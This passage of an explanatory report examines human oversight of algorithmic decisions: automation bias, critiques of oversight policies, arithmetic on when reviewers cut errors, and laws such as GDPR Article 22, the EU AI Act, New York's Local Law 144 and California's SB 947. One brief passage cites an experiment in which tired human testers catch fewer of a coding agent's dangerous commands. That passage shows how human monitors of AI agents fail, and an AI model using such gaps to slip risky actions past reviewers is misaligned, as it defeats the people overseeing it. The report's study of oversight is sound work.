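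Dutch police officers showed a similar pattern in *‘Just like I thought’*, which did not test for prejudice. They used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Officers like these could correct a faulty system, but they would also ignore a good one whenever it contradicted a mistaken hunch. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that fair software can make unfair policing fair.

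### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on government algorithms, from laws and bills to manuals and court rulings. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful". All of them rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable, but the central premise of Green's argument is that people are bad at providing it.

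Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to criticise. Adding a token human is enough to avoid them, at least by the letter of the law. They also don't cover most of the controversial cases, because in criminal justice and child welfare a person usually already makes the final decision.

Giving overseers real discretion does not solve the problem either, according to Green, because people use it badly. London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred in the other direction, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release a defendant. They also tended to make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

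Most accounts of "meaningful" oversight require that the overseer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too heavily. The judges could disagree with the algorithm, but this did not help. Explanations are supposed to help overseers understand the algorithm, but they can make people trust wrong advice more. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

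Green concludes from this that oversight policies themselves cause harm, by reassuring the public about algorithms that agencies should not be using and by shifting blame to whoever is operating the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that those who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the detective.

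He finds the same evasion in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling, which let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it needs to be good enough to justify those changes.

A judge who detains somebody against the algorithm's advice has not necessarily made a mistake, because she may have had information that the algorithm did not use. Green notes that risk scores leave out much of what judges must consider. This is a weaker defence of racial differences in how judges treat defendants with equal scores. Green's claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems rests on a few well-chosen cases. Establishing it more generally would require knowing how many of these systems governments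 would have rejected if they could not promise a human check.

### Trust in a system with an overseer

People apparently feel safer when they hear that a human is watching an AI system, so oversight could give them a false sense of security. *Human oversight of AI*, a research review in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt an AI system, but only limited evidence that the human reduces its risks. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites a 2021 study by Aoki in which people initially trusted a system more if they were told that a human was in the loop. The bank experiment, however, found no increase in perceived fairness from human oversight.

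People may trust a supervised AI system more because of what they expect the supervisor to do. For example, patients may expect a doctor who reviews an AI system's treatment plan to catch its mistakes, explain the plan, listen to objections and take responsibility if it fails. Her presence doesn't guarantee any of this, because she may not understand the plan any better than the patient does, or may lack the authority to change it.

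This gives organisations little incentive to make human review thorough. A hospital that announces that a doctor reviews every plan gains its patients' trust, whether she spends ten minutes or ten seconds on each. Longer reviews cost more money but earn the hospital little more trust, because patients cannot see how long a review takes. Public demand for a human may therefore lead organisations to appoint many reviewers who do little checking.

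### A thousand decisions

If every error does equal harm, a reviewer helps when she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reads them all, corrects 30 of the errors and mistakenly overturns 20 of the 900 sound decisions. That leaves 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 errors, 10 fewer than without her. The table compares her with other hypothetical reviewers.

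| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Sound decisions overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The reviewer above | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| One who interferes more | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| One who overturns 50 decisions at random | 5 | 45 | 140 |

The original reviewer and the random one both overturn 50 decisions, so both agree with the software 95 per cent of the time. Agreement rates are therefore a poor measure of the quality of a review. This is a problem for the official guidance, cited by Green, that treats too much agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated. Similarly, the Catalan staff who almost always agree with RisCanvi's predictions about prisoners are not necessarily careless.

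A reviewer's usefulness also depends on how good the software is. Call the software's error rate *p*, the share of errors she corrects *c*, and the share of sound decisions she overturns *f*. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

In the example, *c* is 0.30 and *f* is 20/900, or about 0.022, so the software must be wrong more than 6.9 per cent of the time for the review to reduce errors. If its developers halve the errors to 50 and the reviewer keeps correcting errors and overturning sound decisions at the same rates, she corrects 15 errors and overturns about 21 sound decisions. That leaves 56 errors, about six more than the software would make without her.

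In-Mind gives the example of an AI system that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 per cent. If the diagnoses are yes-or-no and the mistakes are independent of each other, a doctor and the system disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 180 of these. A doctor who always insisted on her own view would make 200 errors, compared with the system's 100. To improve on the system, she has to recognise which disagreements are among the 80 that she gets right.

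Few people seem able to catch an AI's errors. According to In-Mind, humans and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and when the AI is more accurate than the humans, their involvement tends to make its decisions worse. Together they may still do slightly better than humans alone, so the value of oversight depends partly on whether it replaces an unsupervised machine or an unassisted person. Gaube and colleagues concluded in a 2024 preprint on medical imaging, cited by In-Mind, that ignoring good advice did more harm than following bad advice. The Swiss forecasters who could change an algorithm's estimates also made them slightly less accurate.

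Most of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and other older software, and few studies have yet examined how people oversee the AI systems of 2026. One that does is the experiment with Anthropic's coding agent. If a reviewer caught errors as often as the testers in that experiment blocked dangerous commands, she would correct about 17 of the 100 errors at first and about 5 once she was tired. Her reviews would then do more harm than good if she also overturned six correct decisions.

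Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how harmful the errors are and whom they affect. Errors are seldom equally harmful, so a radiologist who finds 30 missed cancers has done well even if she also orders 40 unnecessary scans. Total errors can also fall while one group fares worse. Suppose the 1,000 decisions concern a majority and a minority group of 500 people each, with 50 errors in each group. A reviewer prone to selective adherence corrects 25 of the errors about the majority but only 5 of those about the minority, and overturns 10 sound decisions in each group. Errors fall from 100 to 90 overall, but those about the minority rise from 50 to 55.

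### What an overseer needs

Human overseers can sometimes recognise a machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), and even Green acknowledges that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The case does not show that most overseers will do the same.

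According to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, people may rely too much on a system when they are under pressure or the task is complex, so the time they have for each decision matters. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 1,000 decisions needs about 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. At 30 seconds each, she finishes in a little over one working day. Employers who bought the software to save labour will be tempted to choose the faster review.

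Having information that the machine lacks probably matters even more. A caseworker who has spoken to the family may know something that isn't in the software's data. An overseer without such knowledge, like the Swiss forecasters, is repeating the machine's task, often with less skill.

Overseers need authority, but it is not enough, since the American judges had plenty of it. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article about the use of high-risk AI systems in courts, points out that the EU's AI Act requires overseers of such systems to have competence, training and support as well as authority. The Act also names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects, including the provider's duty to enable overseers to be aware of the bias. But training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, so awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much.

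Changes to the procedure look more promising. People use an algorithm better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. This loses much of the time the algorithm saves, but it gives overseers a judgment of their own to compare with the suggestion. Having to account for one's decisions to others has also been found to reduce automation bias. This is a reason to be more optimistic about judges, who work in public, than about recruiters, who don't.

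Making people decide for themselves first could also help them keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. Hospitals could set aside some scans for radiologists to read without AI.

### Checking the overseers

An institution can also assume that its overseers will sometimes fail, and plan for that. Laux takes this idea from democratic theory, in which citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and term limits mean they don't have to trust any one official. He calls it "institutionalised distrust" and proposes six principles for applying it to human oversight of AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

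He also distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision as it is made from those who audit or correct it afterwards. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, but the remedies differ. An auditor who reads the records of 10,000 finished decisions can notice that a recruiter corrects mistakes about men more often than mistakes about women. The recruiter, who sees one application at a time, may be unaware of this pattern.

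Any such check requires measuring how well overseers perform, which agreement rates can't do, as the example of the random reviewer shows. An employer could plant decisions it knows to be wrong among the real ones, as the coding experiment did with dangerous commands, and count how many the reviewer catches. It could also plant difficult but sound decisions and count how many the reviewer wrongly overturns. With both figures and an estimate of the software's error rate, it could work out whether the review is worth having.

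Green wants this kind of evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, the agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval.

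How people and algorithms should share the work would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone, since too much human involvement might make them worse. People would decide without the algorithm if it is unreliable and the decision requires a lot of discretion. Swiss respondents' views were somewhat similar, as they accepted AI more readily for insurance premiums than for releasing prisoners.

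Both proposals would give the public more institutional control, including the power to refuse a system. The participants in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton wanted that power, and a human in the loop does not provide it. But council members who receive forty technical reports a year may approve them much as a tired developer approves commands, leaving nobody in the chain who has looked closely.

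### A human hearing without a gain in accuracy

People may be entitled to have a human involved even if the human catches no errors. The job seekers in the hiring experiment valued being able to appeal whatever the error rate, and some workshop participants wanted a hearing for unusual cases. Green cites a philosophical argument that treating an individual justly requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context. He also cites a legal scholar's doubts about a general right to a human decision.

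Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that most research on oversight centres on the judge, doctor or recruiter who uses the system. He argues that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision has room to understand it, question it and change its terms. A recruiter who silently corrects 30 mistakes gives none of the applicants that room, even if she makes the decisions more accurate overall.

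The entitlement can lead to more errors, however. The reviewer who overturns 40 sound decisions leaves 110 errors where the software alone would have made 100. If society requires her review out of respect for the people concerned, ten more of them get the wrong result without having been asked whether they agree to this.

Appeals might reduce the conflict, because people often know something about their own case that the software does not. If 60 of the 100 people with a wrong decision appeal, and 90 of the 900 with a sound one, the original reviewer reads 150 files instead of 1,000. At the same rates as before, she corrects 18 errors and overturns about 2 sound decisions. That leaves 84 errors, compared with 90 when she read every file. She also has more than six times as long for each person, enough to listen to some of them.

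These figures hold only if people with a good case are far more likely to appeal than people without one. The other 40 people with a wrong decision get neither a correction nor a hearing. Green warns that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that those who do ask may wait a long time for a remedy while the harm continues.

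## Laws that require a human in the decision

An appeal protects only people who have a right to one and know about it. The warehouse clerk whose job application was rejected by software within an hour would have different rights depending on where she applied. In the EU, she could often insist that a person review her application. In New York City, she could read statistics about the software. California has just passed a law that would protect her if software recommended firing her from her current job, but the law does not cover her rejected application.

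### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It applies to decisions that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can breach it even if no applicant objects.

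There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

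Green objected that a token human is enough to escape rules about "solely" automated decisions. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities try to prevent this by counting human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who forwards the software's rejections without reading the applications does not meet that standard. But somebody would have to find out how she works, because her approval leaves the same record whether or not she read them.

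Job seekers in the hiring experiment liked AI screening followed by a human choice almost as much as AI that only made suggestions. The two differ a good deal under Article 22, because a rejection at the screening stage is very likely a solely automated decision, even though a human later chooses whom to hire.

The Court of Justice closed another loophole in the article in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's credit scores but left banks to grant or refuse the loans, so it could argue that it made no decisions itself. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could extend to a company that scores job applicants for employers, but a ruling about credit can't settle that.

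Suppose the clerk applied to a firm in Germany. She can ask the firm whether software alone rejected her and how it works. The firm normally has a month to reply, and under a 2025 ruling it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way she can understand, so it cannot just send her a formula. If the firm relied on the contract exception, she can ask for a human to intervene. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must consider anything she adds, such as the reason for a gap in her employment history. If the firm refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Article 22 does not require the firm to keep the vacancy open in the meantime, so somebody else may have the job by the time she gets her review.

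The word "solely" also means that a person can have human involvement in a decision or a right under Article 22 to contest it, but not both. The clerk can contest her rejection if software alone made it, but if a recruiter properly considered her application with the software's help, Article 22 doesn't apply. The job seekers in the hiring experiment valued having both.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

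In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that the Commission meant to let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

This would matter to the clerk because the word "necessary" limits that exception. The present guidelines cite an employer with tens of thousands of applications, who may be unable to draw up a shortlist without software. An employer with 60 applications can hardly make the same argument, since a recruiter could read them in a day. Under the Commission's wording, a recruiter's ability to do the work would no longer prevent the employer from using software alone. The clerk would keep her right to a review afterwards, but more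 employers could reject her without involving a human.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission called the change a clarification, but that description is hard to accept fully because a condition that now excludes some employers would no longer exclude them.

The proposal has advanced, but perhaps without its changes to Article 22. When national governments began negotiating in the Council, the first draft appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises changes on scientific research, sensitive data and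 breach notifications, among others, but lists none to Article 22. That suggests the governments left the article alone or changed it very little, though the summary may have omitted something. Talks with the European Parliament will start only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 stays in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

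### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers software that assists a human as well as software that decides alone, so it reaches many cases that the GDPR's Article 22 misses. It classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This includes being able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

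Neither article generally requires a person to approve each rejection. By Baum and Laux's test, an employer could comply by having a recruiter only on the loop. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

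Articles 14 and 26 do not entitle the clerk to speak to the overseer or to have her application reconsidered. Under other provisions, the employer must tell her if it uses a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. She can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and complain to the authority that supervises the market. If a human took part in the decision, she would learn more about it under these provisions than under Article 22, but she still could not demand a new one.

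Most of these requirements have not yet taken effect. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruiter in 2028 may therefore still be using software that was not designed for human oversight.

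### Britain and Colorado: review on request

The UK kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone without having to show that this is necessary for a contract or that the person consented. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. If the clerk's employment gap came from an illness and the software used that fact, those restrictions could apply to her.

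Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Parliament wrote this test into law, while the EU has left it to guidelines and courts. Ministers can further define what counts as meaningful. In other respects, Britain has done what EDRi feared the EU would do. A British employer may use software to reject a thousand applicants and have a person review only the cases of those who complain.

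People who want a human to decide will see this as a loss. Whether it leaves them worse off depends largely on whether people with good cases are the ones who appeal. Job seekers also valued being able to opt out and have a human evaluate them from the start, which British law does not guarantee.

Colorado's legislature passed a similar right in 2024. Its AI act, as first written, covered decisions such as those on jobs, loans and housing. A person who received an unfavourable decision would get the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and in 2025 lawmakers postponed it before any company had to comply. The act is under revision, so the 2024 text shows how a legislature might write an appeal into law but is weaker evidence of what Coloradans can demand today.

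### New York City: an audit and a notice

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates automated tools that screen job candidates but does not require a human in the decision. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using it.

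The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Suppose it passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent, and the women's **impact ratio** is their rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75

Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it could face a discrimination claim.

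If the clerk applied in New York, she could find out that women pass the screening three-quarters as often as men, but not why she failed it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but Wang and colleagues point out that the city's rules do not require the employer to provide one. No person has to read her application. Her remaining option is to report a missing audit or notice to the city's consumer and worker protection department, which can impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

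Employers can also avoid the law by keeping a human involved. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer who says that recruiters merely consult the score doesn't have to audit the tool or notify anyone, and an outsider can't easily check how much weight the recruiters give the score.

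New York requires the feature that job seekers in the hiring experiment valued least. The requirement is still defensible, because rejected applicants could not calculate the impact ratio themselves.

### California: software that fires and software that hires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), applies from 1 July 2027 to public and private employers of any size and bars them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", they must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other information such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete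 or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens her file and sees that she was on protected leave must reject the flag. A human can help in such a case because the file contains a fact that the timecards don't. But the act also lets the reviewer corroborate the flag from the timecards alone. If the employee was at work and the clock failed to record her, the reviewer would find the same absences and confirm the mistake.

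Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Californian law does not require the reviewer to have any particular training or competence. But it gives the reviewer's conclusion more force than the Act does, because the employer may not use an output that the reviewer has rejected. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence.

The employee receives a written notice when she learns of the decision. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. She does not get an appeal, because the contact person must give her information but does not have to reconsider her case.

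Much will depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts that courts will have to define it. An employer that claims to have given the software's score only 40 per cent of the weight could argue that it owes the employee neither a review nor a notice. The act partly offsets this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But that clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions, while the duties concern discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from an earlier draft, and an employer's lawyer could use the mismatch to argue that the burden does not shift in a dismissal.

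Employees also depend on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the act. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages themselves, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but the legislature removed that right before passing the bill.

Supporters of the law appealed to dignity at least as much as accuracy. In a statement published by the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, union leader Lorena Gonzalez said that the act would "protect the dignity of work". This argument resembles the procedural-justice account of why people want a human involved, although a review that the employee never sees is a rather weak sign of respect.

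The act does not protect the clerk as a job applicant, because it covers only current employees. A broader bill of the same name would have covered hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. She has two other possibilities. Since October 2025, state regulations have applied anti-discrimination rules to automated tools in employment, as the law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes. They help her only if she can connect the rejection with a protected characteristic such as her age or a disability. Wang and colleagues mention a federal age-discrimination claim over automatic rejections that ended in a settlement for American applicants in 2023.

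The other possibility is privacy law. From January 2027, regulations by California's privacy agency will require larger businesses, and some that trade in personal data, to notify people before software makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. People will also be able to ask how the software was used in their case and, in principle, to opt out. But an employer may refuse an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most employers that use hiring software would presumably claim to meet those conditions. So a Californian applicant may get a notice and an explanation, but a human probably won't have to read her application.

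### Clinicians and health insurance

Legislators have been stricter about health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer may use AI in the review, but the AI may not make that decision. Texas went further in 2025 and barred insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part, though they may use these systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

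California's rule lets insurers approve treatment automatically and requires a human only when the decision goes against the patient. Insurers approve most requests, so most don't require human review. The same rule would be far more expensive in hiring, because employers reject nearly every applicant. That may be one reason legislators have been more willing to require a clinician than a recruiter, along with the greater harm a medical mistake can do.

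Most privately insured patients can also appeal to the insurer and then to an independent reviewer. This gives them both a human decision and a right to contest it, a combination that Article 22 does not offer. The clinician may still approve the software's suggestion with little thought, because the rule sets no minimum time for reviewing each file. A California law signed in 2026 extends the principle to treatment by barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

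### Cost and delay

When Newsom vetoed the earlier No Robo Bosses bill, he raised the usual objections to such laws. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that he called its restrictions "overly broad" and complained that businesses would have to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the state should first see how well the coming privacy regulations worked. Senator Jerry McNerney disagreed, but promised a new version without "undue burdens on businesses". The 2026 act addresses the objection mainly by covering less. It drops hiring and promotion, and employers must give notice only after they have relied on the software.

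The staff time required depends greatly on which decisions need a human. An employer with 10,000 applications would need about 833 hours to read each one for five minutes, or roughly five months of one recruiter's time. If software instead rejected 9,500 of the applicants and 5 per cent of those asked for a review, the 475 reviews would take about 158 hours at 20 minutes each, and each person who asked would get four times as much attention. Dismissals are much rarer than applications. A company that dismisses 20 people a year and spends two hours on each review needs only 40 hours, so staff time is a poor argument against the Californian act as passed.

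Employers who complain about the cost of review also tend to leave out the cost of the software's mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which 88 per cent agreed that qualified candidates were being screened out because their CVs did not exactly match the job description. The recruiter would spend some of the 158 hours finding people the employer wanted to hire. This argument is weaker if reviewers overturn sound decisions about as readily as bad ones, as some overseers do.

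Delay is a harder objection to answer because it also harms the people the review is meant to protect. An applicant who needs work may prefer a quick rejection to a careful answer in six weeks. Wang and colleagues cite research in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Yet most of these laws regulate the reviewer and contain little about how long a review may take. The GDPR's one-month limit is an exception, but even a month is a long time in a hiring round. Applicants might value a right to a review within, say, five working days more than a better-qualified reviewer.

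Low penalties may make it cheaper for employers to ignore the law. The California act sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a review took two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, for example, it would cost $120. If the authorities caught one violation in ten, an employer that skipped the review would expect to pay a penalty of $50 on average. Punitive damages and lawyers' fees, which the act also allows, may therefore deter employers more than the penalty does.

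### Which demands have a legal counterpart

Laws provide notice more widely than anything else people ask for. Notice is also among the least controversial requests, judging by the Rutgers survey. A right to a human decision or an appeal usually depends on how much the organisation relied on the software, which the person affected can seldom find out.

About half of the Americans in the same survey wanted AI kept out of decisions such as hiring and parole altogether, but almost no law requires this. Apart from the Texan rule on insurance denials, the nearest equivalents are bans on particular uses. The EU forbids employers to use AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and California will restrict such tools from January 2027. Neither measure would stop an employer from using software to rank CVs. A recruiter who makes the decision with advice from AI complies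 with every law in the table, even if the applicant wants no AI involved.

| Demand | EU | UK | New York City, hiring | California, hiring | California, discipline and firing (from July 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human who decides | Yes, unless a contract, law or consent permits automation | Mainly where sensitive data are used | No | Opt-out from 2027, with a broad exception for hiring | A human must corroborate the decision if the employer relies primarily on software |
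| An appeal | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | No; the employer may refuse a request for an alternative | No general right | No; only a contact for information |
| Notice | Yes | Yes | Yes, ten business days before use | Yes, before use, from 2027 | Yes, with the decision |
| An independent audit for bias | No; providers of hiring software will assess their own systems | No | Yes, every year | No | No |
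| No AI at all | Only bans on particular uses | No | No | No | Only bans on particular uses |

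## Public opinion and the politics of controlling AI

The warehouse clerk's legal rights concern her own job application. Whether employers may use such software at all, and who could order them to stop, are questions of institutional control, and she has little more than a voter's influence over them. Most people polled want somebody outside the AI companies to have that power, but they don't much trust the institutions that might hold it.

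### The power to stop a product

Nearly nine in ten people in the UK want public authorities to be able to stop a dangerous AI product. The figure comes from *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey of 3,513 adults that the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran in October and November 2024. The survey used a probability sample, and 62 per cent of those invited took part. The researchers recruited extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds because surveys tend to miss these groups.

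Eighty-eight per cent of respondents considered it important that a regulator or the government, rather than companies alone, can halt the use of a product that could seriously harm the public. British regulators mostly lack this power, except in some sectors such as medical devices. Respondents also wanted the authorities to be able to monitor risks, set safety standards and obtain safety information from developers.

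Few people chose "don't know", which the institute takes as a sign that these views are widely held. It may also mean that the question was easy, since hardly anyone wants a seriously harmful product to stay on sale. Regulators usually have to act before they know how harmful a product is. The survey did not cover how much evidence they should need, or how many harmless products people would accept losing to catch a dangerous one.

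Respondents also chose from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI. Seventy-two per cent chose laws and regulation, and 65 per cent chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reported 62 and 59 per cent in the first wave, a survey of over 4,000 adults in Britain in November 2022. The 10-point rise in the share choosing laws is too large to be explained by sampling error in samples of this size. But people who say that laws would make them more comfortable may still be uncomfortable with AI once those laws exist.

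People did not want to leave AI safety entirely to the state. When asked who should be most responsible for it, 58 per cent named an independent regulator and 58 per cent named the companies that develop AI. The report's summary could be read to mean that 58 per cent chose both, but the detailed results give a separate figure for each, so as few as 16 per cent may have chosen both. Adults under 45 preferred companies to regulators, while those over 55 preferred regulators.

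The institute followed up in late 2025 with a poll of 1,928 UK adults that covered only regulation. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 89 per cent thought it important that AI is regulated independently and 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing. Eighty-nine per cent also agreed that companies should hold AI products back until they are "proved to be safe", even if this caused delays.

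The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated that figure but can't fully explain it, because only 38 per cent agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules. The word "proved" is a bigger problem. Nobody can prove that a car or a medicine is safe in every use, and people who agreed may have had in mind anything from a week of tests to a ban.

### A choice between kinds of regulation

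In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people choose between regulatory proposals, which is harder than approving each one separately. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

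The proposals varied at random in three ways. They aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, were written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before each set of choices, respondents read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

Safety had by far the largest effect. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also favoured government over technology firms and international over national rules, but by only about a quarter as much. These figures understate the preferences, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the gap must have been about 21 points (12/0.57), so the safety proposal won by roughly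 60 to 40. By the same calculation, governments beat technology firms by only about 53 to 47.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
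| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens generally prefer public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies, but this holds in only four of the seven countries. The preference also varies by field: respondents favoured government regulation of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace. The researchers suggest that people may be more open to private rules in countries whose governments are less able to regulate a complex technology.

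They also describe American policy, which emphasizes innovation, markets and national flexibility, as the approach least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The results support this for innovation and reliance on firms, but not for national rules, since Americans were indifferent between national and international ones.

The experiment did not vary what a regulator could do to pursue an aim. A proposal to strengthen safety might let officials recall a product or might only require a label. The introductions mentioned the benefits of AI in general terms, but the experiment did not tell people what they might give up by choosing safety over innovation. For example, they might wait longer for a new cancer test.

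### Regulation by a government people distrust

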